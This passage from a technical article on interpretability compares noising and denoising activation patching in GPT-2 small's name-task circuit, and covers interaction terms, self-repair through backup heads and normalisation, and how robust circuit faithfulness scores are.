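Here $\Psi$ is the score as a function of the residual stream, $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ averaged over the parallelogram, and the maximum is the strongest curvature in the parallelogram. If the prompts change both states by twice as much and the curvature stays the same, the term can be four times as large. The term is zero if either change is zero, or if the later computation is linear over the whole parallelogram.

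Curvature in later layers also causes the errors in gradient estimates of a head's effect. Exact patching removes those errors, but the effect it measures still includes the interaction term.

If the later computation is nearly linear between the two prompts' states, the two directions give almost the same result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the results differ substantially on the John and Mary task in GPT-2, so switching direction would change the ranking of the heads considerably.

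### Two rankings of the same heads

The heads in GPT-2 small show where such a disagreement comes from, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what most of them do in the name task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the clean prompt's template but used three new names, all different, so no name repeated. The table gives some of the heads' average effects on the logit difference and their ranks among all 144 heads.

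| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
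| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 (also written L9H9) has the largest denoising effect of any head. Its clean output greatly raises the score of "Mary" in a run where nothing else favours that name. Removing the same output from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, from 2.575 to 2.281. Noising even makes head 9.6, a name mover, appear to harm the task, because removing its output raises the logit difference.

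The duplicate token and induction heads show the reverse pattern, and nearly all of their measured importance comes from interaction with other heads. They pass on the position of the first "John", which the S-inhibition heads use to steer the name movers away from it. Restoring this signal in the corrupted run may still redirect the name movers, but it doesn't help, because they can only copy names that are in the sentence and the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". In the clean run, everything that uses the signal is in place, so removing head 5.5 lowers the score by more than a point.

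Each ranking therefore leaves out a different part of the circuit. The top 26 heads under noising, a cut-off that matches the size of the circuit Wang and colleagues found, include all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads. The top 26 under denoising include only one of them, head 5.5. But the four backup heads that behave most like name movers fall from ranks 4 to 12 under denoising to ranks 15 to 128 under noising.

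These are averages over many prompts, and the effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the average effect.

### How later components compensate

Removing head 9.9 does so little harm partly because later components change their outputs when it is gone. Researchers call this *self-repair*. The backup name movers are the best-known example, but in the name task a large share of the self-repair comes from heads that normally make the right answer less likely.

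In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, a negative name mover, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, this head attends back to that token and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. They estimate that this behaviour accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

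If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated all three name movers, overwriting their outputs to remove the information in them, and compared what every later head contributed before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by suppressing less, and the backup heads accounted for much of the rest through a different mechanism.

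A lack of suppression may also explain why head 9.9's denoising effect is so large. When its clean output predicts "Mary" in the corrupted run, the negative heads have no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so they don't lower the name's score as they do in the clean run.

#### Whole layers in Chinchilla

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each attention layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit with how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

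For most prompts and layers, the top answer's logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect, even though replacing a layer's output should also damage later layers that rely on it. In the examples, a single later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

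The result also counts against the first explanation proposed for self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop backups. But McGrath's team studied a model trained without dropout.

A toy model in the same study shows that removing a component can have zero effect for two different reasons. Suppose a component outputs $u$, and a later one adds $f$ to it. If $f$ always cancels the first component's output, that output never reaches the final result, so removing the component changes nothing. If $f$ is normally zero but becomes $u$ when the first component is removed, the removal also changes nothing, even though the first component supplied the whole output in the normal run. An experimenter has to look at the later components to distinguish these cases.

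#### Single heads and normalisation

McGrath's team removed whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used general training text, up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

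Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, across several model families and sizes. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the components after the head overcompensated, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head than with it.

Some of this needs no later head or MLP at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Late heads often point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing one makes the stream shorter, and dividing by a smaller number makes everything that remains count for more. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the factors before and after the removal, and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect. If nothing else in the model responds, the right token's logit changes by

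$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

In an invented example, the logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. The formula also applies to a logit difference, but the first term is proportional to the score, so for a logit difference of 3.5 it would be only 0.07.

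Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head's output is replaced, normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of the head's direct effect, on average across many layers, on the tokens where the head contributes most. They treat this figure as a rough indication, because the raw ratios were so extreme that they had to cap the percentages at 0 and 100. The result also depends on what replaces the output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale factor shrank on about 91 per cent of these tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 99 per cent when it was an average, and on all of them when it was zeros.

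MLP neurons also provide part of the compensation. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's direct effect is 1.0, but removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP could make up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases examined, but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

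This last example also shows that self-repair differs from the interaction term. If the neuron always subtracts 70 per cent of whatever the head adds, the head's effect is 0.3 in both clean and corrupted runs. The interaction is zero because the later computation is linear. Self-repair is still large, because it is measured by comparing the noising effect with the direct effect. Compensation creates an interaction only when it depends on what the other components are doing, so a head with a small interaction term can still have a direct effect several times as large as its measured one.

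#### Why models compensate

Nobody has established why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda originally assumed that training favours self-repair. They became more cautious because normalisation contributes to the repair, and that contribution is a by-product of the arithmetic and of the experimenter's intervention.

To explain the rest, they discuss the idea that each layer improves on a running guess at the next token. Several heads could then do the same job, and the first to do it would also signal to later heads that it is done. If that head were removed, a later one could do the job instead. They support this idea by reporting that backup name movers move names on some ordinary text with nothing removed, and that these heads start doing so in the name task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous token and induction heads don't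 seem to have replacements, which is evidence against the idea. That evidence is anecdotal, but it agrees with the large noising effects of these heads in the name task.

### Effects of groups

A head's interaction term measures its relation to the rest of the model as a whole and doesn't identify the components responsible. To find out whether two particular heads depend on each other, the experimenter has to noise both at once. Write $N(A)$ for the noising effect of head A and $N(A,B)$ for the effect of noising A and B together. Their *cross-interaction* is

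$$C(A,B) = N(A,B) - N(A) - N(B)$$

The interaction term for two heads is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. It measures how much either head's effect changes once the other is gone. In the AND circuit it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because removing one head already breaks the circuit and removing the second changes nothing. In the OR circuit it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because removing a head has an effect only when the other is missing. For larger groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every trio and so on.

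All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous token, duplicate token or induction head had negative cross-interactions, as one would expect if these heads form a chain in which each is useless without the other. The largest in magnitude was −0.503, for heads 8.6 and 5.5.

The backup heads were less predictable. When the name movers were removed, the effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Their own interaction terms are negative, as expected of a backup, so a negative term alone doesn't show which component a head backs up, if any.

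An MLP's measured effect can also depend on the other MLPs. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the same study, ablating the second MLP lowered the score for this task by 0.374, ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects. Earlier work had described the early MLPs as mostly a chain, in which case the joint effect should have been smaller than the sum.

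#### Removing everything costs less than removing the circuit

In the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated whole sets of heads at all positions, using outputs from the sentences with three different names, and measured how much the logit difference fell.

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
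| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every attention head lowers the logit difference less than removing only the 26 that do the task (the circuit), both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. With the circuit intact, removing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit removed, removing them raises it by about 1.08, so in that state they must have been pushing the model towards "John". The cross-interaction between the two sets is the difference between these two changes, −2.52.

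Whether the 118 heads help or harm the task depends on whether the circuit is working. A ranking built from single removals reflects only their effect when the circuit is working, because each removal leaves the other 143 heads in place.

### What faithfulness scores inherit

After finding a set of heads, researchers usually test it by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the model's performance remains, which is called the set's *faithfulness*. The drop in performance is the noising effect of all the components outside the set, so it includes every interaction among them. Two heads outside the set may each matter but have effects that cancel, so the set could score close to 100 per cent even though it omits both.

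Redundancy can also hide what a circuit is missing. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the whole task. One alone is perfectly faithful but describes only half of what the model uses. They therefore also removed groups of heads from both their circuit and the full model and compared the results. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads was about as faithful as the 26-head one. But after they removed the name movers from both the simpler circuit and the full model, the full model did far better because it still had its backups.

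They used the same idea to check that each of the 26 heads belonged in the circuit. Some heads make no visible difference until others are missing, so for each head they looked for a group of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. With that group removed, every head changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how the experimenter ablates the heads outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, surveyed these choices and found that seemingly minor changes in method can alter the score considerably. They conclude that the score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

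The 87 per cent that Wang's team reported for the name circuit corresponds to a loss of 0.46. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a loss of 1.44 for the same 26 heads. The first test used average outputs over sentences with three different names as replacements, and kept each of the circuit's heads only at its own position. The second used replacement outputs from single sentences and kept the circuit's heads at every position. The loss was three times as large in the second test even though more of the model was left intact, so the choice of replacement probably accounts for most of the difference.

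### Responses and their limits

Reporting the effect in both directions is the response that needs the least compute. All heads share the same clean and corrupted runs, so the second direction adds one run per head and prompt pair. It would have caught every head that one of the rankings above missed. The replacement output must come from a real prompt, because with an average output the four runs no longer correspond to two inputs, and the decomposition into a pure effect and an interaction doesn't apply.

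Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance to researchers who use only noising. The purpose of a circuit search is to find which heads matter, not to measure exactly how much, and a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial compensation. Rushing and Nanda therefore expect errors mainly for heads near the cut-off. But in the name task, noising moved head 9.6, a name mover, from 2nd place to 142nd. Researchers who selected heads by the size of the effect, ignoring its sign, would keep head 9.6, since 0.473 is still a large effect, but would describe it as harmful.

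They also suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or using path patching. Each removes some compensation from the measurement, so the result is closer to the head's direct contribution but further from how the prediction would change if the head failed in the running model.

Patching groups of heads can reveal backups, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, few enough to test, but the 26 circuit heads alone form more than 67 million groups. Researchers therefore need some idea of which heads to group before they start, and in the name task that idea came from a long manual investigation.

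Another option is to choose prompt pairs that differ less. When the corrupted prompts replaced names symmetrically and kept one name repeated, the interaction terms in GPT-2 small almost disappeared and the two rankings nearly agreed. But all four induction heads would have dropped out of the top 26 by noising, including head 5.5, which had ranked second. Both prompts now contained a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition responded similarly to both. Small interactions can therefore mean that the experiment no longer tests part of the mechanism, so it is better to use several kinds of corrupted prompt than only the kind that gives the smallest interactions.

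Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to keep the interaction term and use it as a clue to a head's role. In the name task, the heads fall into recognisable clusters. Name movers and some of their backups typically have a large denoising effect and a negative interaction. Heads that prepare information for others typically have a denoising effect near zero and a positive interaction. The negative name movers have a harmful denoising effect and a positive interaction.

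The sign of a head's interaction term isn't enough to show how the head relates to particular other heads, so pairwise measurements are needed. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interaction terms, but their relations with the S-inhibition heads are opposite. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 makes the induction heads less useful. It also halves the harm done by the negative name movers, with the effect of head 10.7 going from −1.25 to −0.62.

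The clusters are also easy to interpret partly because GPT-2 small divides this task among distinct groups of heads, and because researchers already knew those groups. When many components each contribute a little to every function, an interaction term mixes their relations together. Researchers could still compute the term for every head, but they would have no independent account of the circuit to check their interpretation against.
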